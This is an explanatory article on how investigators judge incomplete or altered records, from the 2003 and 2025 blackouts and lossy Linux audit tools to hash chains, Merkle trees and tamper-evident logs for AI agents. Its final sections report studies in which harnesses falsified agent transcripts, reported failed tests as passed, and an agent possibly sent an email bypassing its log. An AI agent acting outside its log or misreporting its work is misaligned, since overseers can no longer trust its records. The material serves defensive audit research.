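On August 14, 2003, a power failure hit parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reports more than 800 events, such as lines opening and generators disconnecting, most of them between 4:06 and 4:12 p.m. If 700 were spread evenly over those six minutes, one happened about every half second, so clocks accurate to 0.3 seconds could not have put neighbouring events in order.

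The investigators collected more than 10,000 files, including control system logs, alarm logs, recordings of electrical faults and transcripts of telephone calls. Much of the data carried time stamps, but the method of stamping varied by source, and not all the stamps were synchronized to the US standard clock in Boulder, Colorado. The Task Force calls checking the times of specific events a large and sometimes difficult task. It thinks wider use of synchronized recorders would have made the work significantly faster and easier.

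The investigators published a timeline on September 12, four weeks after the blackout. It described the main events in sequence but explicitly left open what caused them and who was at fault. According to the report, the unsynchronized recorders made the correct sequence harder to find, but it does not claim that they led to a wrong one. The investigators were eventually able to time some stages quite precisely, placing both the loss of lines in Michigan and the separation of Ohio from Pennsylvania between 16:10:36 and 16:10:38.6.

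A planning standard from the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's reliability rules, already required devices for recording disturbances, but many of them were not synchronized to a common time. In February 2004, NERC gave its regional councils a year to define criteria for synchronized recorders in key power plants and substations. The Task Force wanted regulators to go further and require GPS-synchronized recorders at every category of facility whose data a future investigation might need. It said the cost was relatively modest. It also wanted recorders to stamp data at the point of observation, so that events would not appear in the wrong order, as they can when a control center stamps reports on arrival.

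### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Investigators in Europe had the same difficulty two decades later. Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on April 28, 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report on March 20, 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, many interacting factors led to fast voltage increases and a cascade of generator disconnections in Spain.

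The slides for the press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), give the main sequence:

| Spanish time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of continental Europe |
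| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

Rising voltage and disconnections caused each other. Some plants had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the power that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid. The slides attribute the voltage increase at 12:32:57 to the loss of that absorption after a generator's transformer disconnected. They also describe a cascade in which high voltage disconnected generators. To decide whether a particular plant disconnected because of the rise, added to it, or both, an investigator needs to know the voltage just before the plant disconnected.

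The panel that investigated the grid incident in Spain and Portugal found the exact order of many events difficult to determine, because they came so close together and "not all data is time-synchronised with sufficient accuracy". *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), published by WattClarity, a website about the Australian electricity market, quotes the relevant passages. Some events happened in parts of the network that the transmission operators could not fully observe, and the panel warns that its table of events may omit some disconnections.

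The panel also had trouble getting data. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, some information from Spanish entities was still missing when the panel wrote its earlier factual report. In its final report, the panel still could not identify why some generators had disconnected before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. Those recordings would also have helped establish the order of events, because a fault recorder that stores a plant's voltage and breaker state on one clock shows which changed first, even if the clock is wrong.

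Paul McArdle, who wrote the WattClarity article, wonders how complete the panel's diagram of root causes can be with such gaps. His doubt applies more strongly to individual plants than to the blackout as a whole. The slides give times only to the whole second, so the losses at 12:33:16 and 12:33:17 may have been a fraction of a second apart. The other steps in the table are all more than a second apart, so clock errors of a few tenths of a second would not reverse their order. The same errors could easily change the apparent order of the disconnections in five provinces that the slides place at 12:33:17, which would undermine any claim that one of those plants set off another.

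## When records are missing

The owners of some Spanish generators said they had no fault recordings, a problem that more accurate clocks would not have solved. When a log has no entry for an event, the event may not have happened, it may have happened without leaving an entry, or the entry may exist but the investigator has not found it. To decide between these explanations, an investigator has to estimate the log's completeness, the share of relevant events for which an entry still exists.

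### How entries go missing

Many events leave no log entry because nobody set the system up to record them. Some Linux security tools, for example, help reconstruct intrusions by building a provenance graph, a diagram of which processes, files and connections influenced which others. Most of these tools collect their data by watching system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux 6.14 has 407 system calls, and each tool watches only some of them. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such tools and found that those based on system calls watch very different sets, and that none of the developers had checked whether their set was large enough to give a complete graph.

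A busy system can also produce entries faster than it can store them. *Ellipsis* (2022) describes how this happens in Linux's built-in audit system. When a program makes a system call, the kernel compares it with the administrator's rules. If a rule matches, the kernel puts an entry in a buffer in memory and lets the program continue. Background programs, including auditd, later move the entries out of the buffer for storage. If entries arrive faster than these programs can remove them, the buffer overflows and the system loses entries.

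Suppose the buffer holds 320 entries, the kernel produces 10,000 a second and the background programs can store 2,000 a second. The buffer fills in 0.04 seconds, and from then on the system loses 80% of new entries. A buffer ten times as large would fill in 0.4 seconds, and the system would then lose entries at the same rate.

Some logs have a fixed size and, when full, overwrite their oldest entries. A log with room for 500,000 entries covers almost six days at one entry a second, but only about eight minutes at a thousand a second. A burst of activity can therefore erase earlier entries, which may show how the trouble began.

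A power failure destroys any entries that the system has not yet written to permanent storage, usually the most recent ones. Organizations also delete old logs on a schedule, sometimes after a minimum period set by law, so a log may be gone before anybody suspects it matters. A company may also still have a record but not hand it over, because it is hiding the record or cannot find it.

### How much audit tools lose

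It is easy to measure losses if the tester knows how many events there were. Houssel and colleagues made 50,000 connections to a web server, wrote 50,000 files and ran a small program 50,000 times. They then counted how many of these events each tool had recorded:

share lost = 1 − (events recorded / events expected).

*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) reports a harsher test, in which a program flooded the machine with system calls. The lower half of the table shows the results.

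| Tool | Test | Share of events lost |
|---|---|---|
| SPADE, which relies on auditd | Three workloads (Houssel and colleagues) | 91–99% |
| ConProv | Same | More than 97% |
| CamFlow | Same | 95–96% in two workloads, none in the third |
| eAudit | Same | None |
| Sysdig | Flood on 32-core machines (*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*) | 98.5–98.9% |
| LTTng | Same | About 60–72% |
| Linux's audit system | Same | Nearly all |
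| NoDrop | Same | None |

The tools that lost nothing show that heavy losses are avoidable. NoDrop is the flood study's own design. Sekar, Kimm and Aich presented their tool in *eAudit* after experiments on the shortcomings of existing tools, including auditd and Sysdig, which they call the most popular. However, eAudit stores only a raw stream of system calls, so somebody has to build the graph later.

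These figures do not apply to a computer under light load. Few computers write 50,000 files in quick succession all day, although Houssel and colleagues describe their workloads as typical of production systems. Their formula also counts an event as lost if the tool never monitored that kind of event, as well as if it dropped the entry. Linux's audit system counts the events it could not process. This count should be at or near zero on a normal system, according to *Tuning auditd*, a guide for administrators from Linux Audit. A count of 5,000 shows that the log is incomplete, but not which events are missing.

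Averages are also misleading because losses come in bursts. A machine may record nearly everything for months and then lose almost everything for ten seconds. An intruder can cause such a burst by flooding the log while doing something they want to hide. In the flood test, Linux's audit system lost nearly all events even when the flooding program ran at 1% of its top speed.

### What silence proves

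The absence of an entry has a likelihood ratio, just as an entry does. In the valve example, the log has no "valve open" entry in 2% of the start-ups in which the valve opens and in 98% of those in which it stays shut. If the logger is working properly, the absence of the entry favours "did not open" by 0.98 / 0.02, or 49 to 1.

Now suppose the logger loses 30% of its entries at random. When the valve opens, the entry survives in 0.98 × 0.7 = 68.6% of start-ups and is absent in the other 31.4%. When the valve stays shut, a false entry survives in 1.4% of start-ups, so the log is silent in 98.6%. The ratio falls to

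0.986 / 0.314 = about 3.1.

The table shows how quickly the absence of a record becomes weaker evidence as more records are lost. The last column assumes, as before, that the valve opens in one start-up out of ten.

| Entries lost at random | Ratio in favour of "did not open" | Probability that the valve opened, given no entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 33 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 1.3% |
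| 30% | 3.1 | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 9.1% |

If a log misses 90% of events, roughly the rate for many of the tested tools, finding nothing in it barely changes the investigator's initial 10% probability that the event happened.

Losing some entries does not weaken the evidence from those that survive. With 30% losses, the likelihood ratio for a surviving entry is 0.686 / 0.014, which is still 49. An investigator can therefore rely on the entries in a lossy log but can conclude almost nothing from a missing one.

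All this assumes that entries are lost at random, but often they are not. The event itself may cause the loss, for instance if opening the valve sets off so many alarms that the logger cannot keep up. Suppose the logger loses 1% of the plant's entries overall, but half of the "valve open" entries. An investigator who knew only the overall figure would treat the lack of an entry as 33-to-1 evidence that the valve stayed shut. The correct ratio is 0.98 / 0.51, or about 2 to 1.

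Other entries can help show whether the logger was working. If the same logger stores a temperature every second and those readings also stop, the logger was probably down, and the lack of a valve entry doesn't show whether the valve moved. The gap may itself be evidence of a power cut. If the temperatures continue, the logger was running, but it could still have been losing one kind of entry.

### Estimating the events that no log recorded

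Houssel and colleagues could measure losses because they had created the events. After an accident, nobody knows the true number of events, but investigators can estimate it from two logs that miss events independently. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks.

Suppose log A contains 80 events, log B contains 60, and 48 of them appear in both. A recorded 48 of the 60 events in B, so its completeness is about 80%. If A's 80 events are 80% of the total, there were about 100:

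estimated total = (80 × 60) / 48 = 100.

Together the logs contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different events, which leaves about 8 that neither recorded. Chance alone gives the estimate of 100 a standard deviation of about 4, so the number missed could easily be 4 or 12.

The method fails if both logs were down at the same time. If there were really 125 events, and a power cut stopped both logs during 25 of them, the logs would contain the same 80, 60 and 48 events as before, and the estimate would still be 100. The investigator would think that 8 events were missing when the number was 33. The estimate would be the same however many events happened during the power cut, because it depends only on events that at least one log recorded.

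The estimate is also too low when some events are harder to record than others. Suppose there are 50 large events, which each log records 90% of the time, and 50 small ones, which each log records 10% of the time. Each log would then contain about 50 events, with about 41 in common, and the formula would give an estimate of 61 events instead of 100. The logs overlap this much because both record most of the large events and miss most of the small ones.

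Other errors push the estimate up. If clock errors hide 8 of the 48 matches, the estimated total rises from 100 to 120, since 80 × 60 / 40 = 120. The estimate also rises if the two systems divide the events between them, because few events then appear in both logs, even if together they miss nothing. Investigators can use the same method to compare an AI agent's transcript with an outside record, provided the two did not depend on the same logging software.

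### OpenAI's lost audit logs

In February 2026, OpenAI found that it had been losing entries from some customers' audit logs for about three months. Businesses use these logs to see, for example, who created an API key, a secret code that lets software use OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's own account (2026), its engineers split one large service into several smaller ones in November 2025. In one of the new services, they did not correctly set a configuration value needed to publish audit entries, so the service dropped the entries for the functions they had moved to it.

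OpenAI's alerts missed the problem because an unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring. The company also had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. It learned of the loss from customers and opened an incident at 4:47 p.m. Pacific time on February 19, 2026. Its engineers then found other logs that had recorded the failed attempts to write audit entries. They deployed a fix at 7:04 p.m.

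A customer who searched the log in January for a key created by an intruder might have found nothing. If the function that creates keys was affected, the log would have had no entry whether or not the intruder had created a key, so the absence of an entry had a likelihood ratio of 1. The log might still have looked normal, because functions that had not moved to the faulty service could still produce entries.

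OpenAI set out to rebuild the missing entries from its databases, but the rebuilt entries contain less than the originals would have. The loss affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of keys, users and projects. For several kinds of update, OpenAI could reconstruct only the latest change to each item, because neither it nor its cloud provider, Microsoft's Azure, had kept a full history of changes. It also permanently lost the information an investigator would most want after a break-in, which is who made each change and from which internet address.

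OpenAI now monitors for unexpected drops in each type of entry, because monitoring only the total could miss the loss of a type that makes up 1% of entries. It is also adding the details of who made each change to its databases, as a second source. It advised affected customers to consider their own identity and change-management logs, which could show who made a change if OpenAI's logs could not.

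### Benavides v. Tesla

Sometimes the owner of a record wrongly says it does not exist. On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through a T-intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him. McGee said he had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had looked away to find a phone he had dropped.

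After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packs video and other data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Engineers can turn the snapshot into a video that shows what the car detected and planned to do. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot immediately after the crash and that Tesla's server confirmed receipt. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, a standard deletion step that removes the file's name from the storage directory but leaves the data in place until the computer overwrites them.

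Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla and began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced video from the forward-facing camera and diagnostic logs, but said it had never received the complete snapshot. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. That October, a hacker known online as greentheonly examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's storage for the plaintiffs. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla's server had received the snapshot.

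The local copy could easily have been lost. Tesla had proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to check its contents, and the hacker objected. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that switching on the computer starts automatic processes, such as software updates, that put the snapshot at risk. Somebody had apparently switched it on before, when a police investigator took it to a Tesla service center in June 2019. The technician there swore that he had never switched it on, but Tesla later withdrew that testimony and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

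Judge Beth Bloom ruled on the dispute before the trial, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), dated April 14. She found that Tesla had possessed the snapshot on its servers all along and had negligently failed to find it in time. She did not find enough evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing it, and was not persuaded that it had deliberately tried to destroy evidence. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs related to the snapshot but refused to enter judgment against the company without a trial, partly because the plaintiffs now had the data and three months to prepare.

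Tesla said its search had failed. According to the company, its system normally indexes a snapshot by the ID of the car's Autopilot computer and then by a second number for the trip. Tesla said it found neither number for this crash and concluded that the car had not sent the file. That conclusion depended on the index being complete, because a file missing from the index could still have been sent. The car's storage held better evidence, a confirmation from the server that did not depend on whether Tesla had indexed the file correctly.

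The plaintiffs claimed that Tesla had indexed the snapshot properly, that someone at the company had then tried to delete it from the servers, and that Tesla had steered the police away from the data. At trial, a software engineer and manager from the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which takes the plaintiffs' side, quotes the police investigator's testimony that a Tesla lawyer told him what to write in his letter requesting data. Electrek argues that the lawyer worded the letter to leave out the snapshot.

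Tesla denies hiding anything. Its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) says the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that the relevant data had not been deleted or corrupted. The motion also says the court found no cover-up. In its April order, however, the court found only that the evidence of intent was insufficient.

The recovered data did not settle who was to blame. In the video made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At a steady 62 mph, those distances correspond to 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

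In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) puts the award at $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The claims against Tesla concerned the car's design and the company's warnings, so the verdict is not a finding that Tesla hid data. According to Tesla's motion, the judge held that the data dispute was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew the car was defective. Tesla says that argument unfairly influenced the jury.

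In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has asked the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, rather than a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate urged the court in September 2026 to let the verdict stand, and the appeal was still pending that autumn.

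## How records are altered and how alteration is detected

A record that still exists may be false or incomplete because somebody tampered with it. Take a log of five hourly temperature readings from a chemical reactor: 61, 64, 97, 72 and 66 °C. The 97 is evidence that the reactor overheated. An investigator could miss it for any of these reasons:

- The software wrote 67 instead of 97 in the first place.
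- Somebody later changed the 97 to 67.
- Somebody deleted the third entry.
- Somebody cut off the log after the second entry, so that the readings seem simply to have stopped.

A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since the software wrote them. It is tamper-evident if an examiner can detect later changes, even if nothing prevents them. A log can have both properties and still contain readings that were false when they were recorded.

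### The hash chain

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and it changes if the data change. In a hash chain, every entry gets a hash that depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

The latest hash therefore depends on every entry so far. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A toy function can show how the chain works. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the reading and keeps the last three digits. With a starting value of 123 and a first reading of 61, the calculation is 37 × 123 + 61 = 4,612, so the first hash is 612.

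| Entry | Original reading | Stored hash | Reading after the edit | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 612 | 61 | 612 |
| 2 | 64 | 708 | 64 | 708 |
| 3 | 97 | 293 | **67** | **263** |
| 4 | 72 | 913 | 72 | **803** |
| 5 | 66 | 847 | 66 | **777** |

An examiner who recomputes the hashes gets 263 for the third entry instead of the stored 293. Replacing the stored hash with 263 only moves the mismatch to the fourth entry, whose hash of 913 was computed from 293. Deleting the third entry also breaks the chain, because 708 followed by a reading of 72 gives 268, not the stored 913.

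The chain shows that the entries fit together, but they may not be the original ones. Anyone who controls the logging software can recompute every hash from the third entry onward, and the new chain, which ends in 777, is as consistent as the old one. An examiner can detect the change only if somebody else kept the old final hash, 847.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a system for controlling what AI agents may do. The system numbers the rows of its log and links each row to the previous one. A checking function reports whether the first break is a missing number, a wrong link or a changed row. If an administrator rewrites the whole table, however, the change can be detected only by comparing the table with a hash stored elsewhere.

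### Keys that the machine erases

A secret key makes the chain harder to forge. For each entry, the logging machine combines the latest hash with the key to compute a short code, which it stores with the entry. Nobody without the key can produce the right code for a changed entry, but an intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key.

The solution is to replace the key after every entry and erase the old one, which cryptographers call forward security. Bellare and Yee (2001) applied the idea to access logs in a paper whose first version dates to 1998. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, set out a full procedure:

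1. The logging machine shares a first key, *A*₀, with a trusted computer elsewhere.
2. For each entry, it encrypts the content, extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute a code for the new hash.
3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ), and erases the current one.

A hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds key 1,001 and can compute key 1,002, but cannot recover key 1,000 or any earlier one. The trusted computer still has *A*₀, so it can compute every key and check every code. If the intruder changes an old entry and recomputes the whole chain, the codes will be wrong.

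The method protects only entries written before the break-in. After that, the intruder controls what the machine records. An entry is also unprotected if the intruder breaks in after the machine writes it but before the machine replaces its key. Anyone who holds *A*₀ could forge the entire log, so the codes are convincing only to people who trust the computer that stores *A*₀.

Schneier and Kelsey present their method as a compromise for machines that are seldom online. A machine with a fast, reliable connection could simply send each entry to the trusted computer immediately after writing it.

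### Logs that end too early

A hash chain alone does not reveal that entries have been cut from the end of a log. If somebody removes the last three temperature readings, the remaining hashes, 612 and 708, still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this weakness in *Agent Flight Recorder*, a proposal for logging AI agents. They edited or deleted single entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten changes and missed the one to the final entry, because no later hash depended on it. The 90% detection rate depends on the positions they chose, since a change at a random position would almost always break the chain.

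In Schneier and Kelsey's procedure, the machine closes a log by writing a final entry with the time and then erasing the last key, so nobody can later shorten the log and close it again. The machine also registers each log with the trusted computer when it starts the log, so nobody can delete the whole log and claim that it never existed.

A log still in use has no closing entry, but the software can write heartbeats, which are entries made at fixed intervals even when nothing happens. Suppose a machine writes one every minute and an investigator copies the log at 2:00 p.m. If the last heartbeat is from 1:12 p.m., about 48 minutes of entries are missing. Somebody may have deleted them, or the machine may have lost power and never written them. The gap alone does not show which.

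An intruder who still controls the machine can keep the heartbeats going, so the entries also need numbers. Suppose the intruder arrives after entry 1,000 and deletes the last 11 entries. The machine has already erased the keys for those entries, so the intruder cannot write replacements with valid codes. Any new entries with valid codes begin at 1,001, leaving a visible gap after 989.

### Hash trees

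An examiner who holds only the latest hash in a chain of a million log entries has to recompute nearly the whole chain to confirm that one early entry belongs to it. A hash tree (or Merkle tree) reduces this to about 20 steps.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the tree with four records. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and finally hashes the two pair hashes together to get a single top hash. To check that record 3 is in the log, an examiner hashes it, combines the result with the hash of record 4, and combines that with the pair hash of records 1 and 2. If the outcome equals the published top hash, record 3 is in the log unchanged. The proof needed two hashes from the log's operator. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so 20 hashes are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

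The tree's savings over a hash chain grow with the log. In a test reported in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) needed 3 kilobytes to prove that an entry belonged to a log of 80 million entries, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. Their tree can also prove that today's log contains everything in last month's log, unchanged and in the same order.

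The second proof matters because an operator may keep two versions of a log. The owner of the chemical plant could show its insurer a log with the 97 and a regulator a log with 67, each with a valid tree. Neither the insurer nor the regulator could find the fraud alone, but they would find it by comparing top hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues created such a split at ten points in a log. The chain and the tree revealed none of them, but comparison with previously published hashes revealed all ten.

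Certificate Transparency uses hash trees in public logs of the certificates that browsers rely on to identify websites. Website owners can search the logs for certificates that somebody obtained fraudulently in their name. The system depends on people checking the logs, as Crosby and Wallach stress for tamper-evident logs generally. If an operator knows that nobody will check a particular top hash, tampering with the entries it covers may go unnoticed.

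### Copies beyond the operator's control

Almost anyone can act as an outside witness, because holding a 32-byte hash requires no access to the log's contents. The witness may be a customer, an auditor, a time-stamping service or a public blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly). *NovaFabric* (2026), another proposal for AI agents, traces the linking of hashes for time-stamping to Haber and Stornetta. It adds a trusted time stamp to the sealed record of each agent session.

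If a witness receives the hash 847 from the temperature log at noon, the five readings existed in exactly that form by noon. They may still be false, or older than they appear. If the last hash the witness received was 708, somebody could change the third reading without contradicting that hash. The more often the witness gets a new hash, the fewer readings are open to this kind of change.

An investigator also cannot recover destroyed data from a hash and needs a full copy of the log to do so. The witness can tell that a log ending in 777 is not the original, but cannot work out from the number 847 that the missing reading was 97.

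Logging machines can also be used to check one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that each machine regularly record another machine's latest hash in its own log. An intruder who controls one machine then cannot alter its earlier entries without contradicting the hashes stored on the others.

None of these methods prevents deletion. Schneier and Kelsey say that only write-once storage, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout, can do that, and they recall that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Printers can fail, however, as the alarm printer at Three Mile Island did when it fell behind and jammed. Some cloud services offer storage that blocks changes to a file, or its deletion, for a set period, but users have to trust the service. Write-once storage preserves whatever it receives, including entries that were false when written or that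 somebody altered before they arrived.

### When an intact record is false

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while replaying recordings of normal readings to the operators. A hash chain over the false readings would have passed verification, because it detects only changes made after the readings are recorded. The physical evidence contradicted the readings, as centrifuges failed and Iran took about a thousand of them out of service around the end of 2009.

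The valve example from earlier shows how much a successful integrity check strengthens a log entry as evidence. The entry "valve open" appears in 98% of the start-ups in which the valve opens. A faulty switch also produces it in 2% of the start-ups in which the valve does not open. Suppose that somebody adds a false entry afterward in another 3% of those. The likelihood ratio for an unprotected entry is then 0.98 / 0.05, or about 20. If an outside witness's hash shows that nobody has changed the log since the start-up, the 3% drops out and the ratio rises to 49. Stronger cryptography cannot raise it further, because the remaining errors come from the switch.

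### Tamper-evident logs for AI agents

An AI agent runs inside a harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and usually also writes the transcript. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 harnesses and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept a log to which the harness could only add entries, but the harness itself wrote those entries. The other thirteen had no such log.

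Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to one harness and made it write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had not produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain check because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

Harnesses can also omit parts of a run from the transcript unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but its transcript includes neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 transcripts were missing tool calls for this reason or because the harness had rejected a call's arguments.

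Careful reading is a poor substitute for a technical check. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 transcripts and asked three AI models and 20 people whether somebody had altered them. Three people read each altered copy, and their majority answer counted as the human judgment.

| Reader | Altered transcripts judged altered | Unaltered transcripts judged altered | Likelihood ratio of the verdict "altered" |
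|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 2.5 |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% | 3.7 |

The verdict "unaltered" was also weak evidence. Human readers gave it to 90% of unaltered transcripts and 63% of altered ones, so it favoured an unaltered transcript by only about 1.4 to 1. The researchers had made the changes hard to spot, so clumsy ones would probably be easier to find.

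The researchers exposed all 28 false records by comparing the transcript with a second record, a ledger kept outside the harness. One logger, between the harness and the model, stored every request and reply. Another, in the computing environment, stored which programs ran and which files changed. Anything only in the ledger had been omitted from the transcript, and anything only in the transcript had been invented or changed.

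In a later test, the researchers fixed the rules for the comparison before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented content raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered transcripts. Another test found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exemptions named in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered transcripts. Further exemptions, some written after the researchers had read those transcripts, cut the false alarms to one. The first of these two tests is therefore better evidence of how the method would perform on new transcripts.

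The two loggers cover different errors. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues had the harness tell the model that a software test had passed, whether or not it had. In the 11 runs where the test failed, the message record contained the false report, because the model had received it, but the environment logger had stored the test program's exit code, which showed the failure. For the last program an agent runs, however, the exit code may be the only outside evidence, because the harness never sends that program's output to the model.

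The same problem arises when a signed log is missing an action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed, its hash chain verifies, and it lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which other staff run, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

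Zhao and colleagues prove that signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the log's hashes cannot show whether an agent took an action that never entered its log. Such an action changes none of them, so they verify either way. A successful check therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 on the question of whether the agent did anything else. The proof concerns only what an agent's own log can establish, and the gateway's log is useful because the agent does not write it.

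Refuting the firm's claim also takes less evidence than supporting it. One email from the agent without an approval refutes it, provided the log of approvals is complete. To support it, an auditor must match every external email to an approval, using an independent record in which all such emails would appear.

### Cost, privacy and trust

Tamper-evident logging adds little time or storage for most agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an action with their full system and 20.3 microseconds with plain logging. About one action in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the system also prepared a hash for publication. An agent that takes 10,000 actions would spend about three seconds longer on logging. Its log would be 2.4 megabytes larger, since each entry takes up 512 bytes instead of 272. These figures come mostly from simulated workloads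 on one computer.

*AuditWeave* (2026), a similar proposal, reports that recording an event in its hash chain takes 93 times as long as adding an item to a list in memory. It still records about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, or one every 22 microseconds. An AI model typically takes a thousand times longer to produce a single reply.

In a log of system calls that receives 10,000 entries a second, an extra 27 microseconds per entry would use more than a quarter of a processor core. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) therefore presents a system that runs inside the Linux kernel, with a variant that reduces the log there to save more time. Working in the kernel also lets the system protect an entry before it joins the queue for storage, where an intruder might otherwise change it.

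Publishing hashes on a blockchain costs more the more often it happens. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and estimated the price for 100,000 actions, assuming one action a second and fixed fees:

| Actions per published hash | Time exposed to undetected change | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on top of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
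| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Many users don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that partners who have agreed on an auditor may do better with a time-stamping service or a shared public log. A blockchain is mainly useful when two organizations have a dispute and didn't agree on a witness beforehand.

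Privacy law can require a company to erase customers' letters or medical details from an agent's log, but deleting an entry would break the hash chain. aiAuthZ avoids this conflict by calculating its hashes from fingerprints of the content. The system can later erase the encrypted content and leave the row in place, so the chain still passes verification. An investigator can then see that the system allowed an action, but not everything the action involved.

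*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each entry separately, so a company can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. But a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every entry in it. The system leaves out the model's chain of thought, partly because of privacy and contractual restrictions. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that erasing keys satisfies European data protection law, since that depends partly on whether the remaining data can identify someone.

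*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) raises the hardest objection to answer, which is that a company running its own tamper-evident log still asks others to trust it. Publishing the log's hashes helps outsiders detect later changes, but the company can delay publication or route an action around the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that outsiders watch for late hashes. For actions routed around the recorder, they propose future work on secure hardware that could prove to outsiders that the recorder was running unmodified software.

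Dai and colleagues' ledger also depends on the operator being honest. To check it against records the operator could not control, they retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. The provider was independent of the researchers who ran the agents. When an AI company tests its own model on its own computers, the company may control the harness, the ledger and the provider's copies.

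## How investigators get from records to a cause

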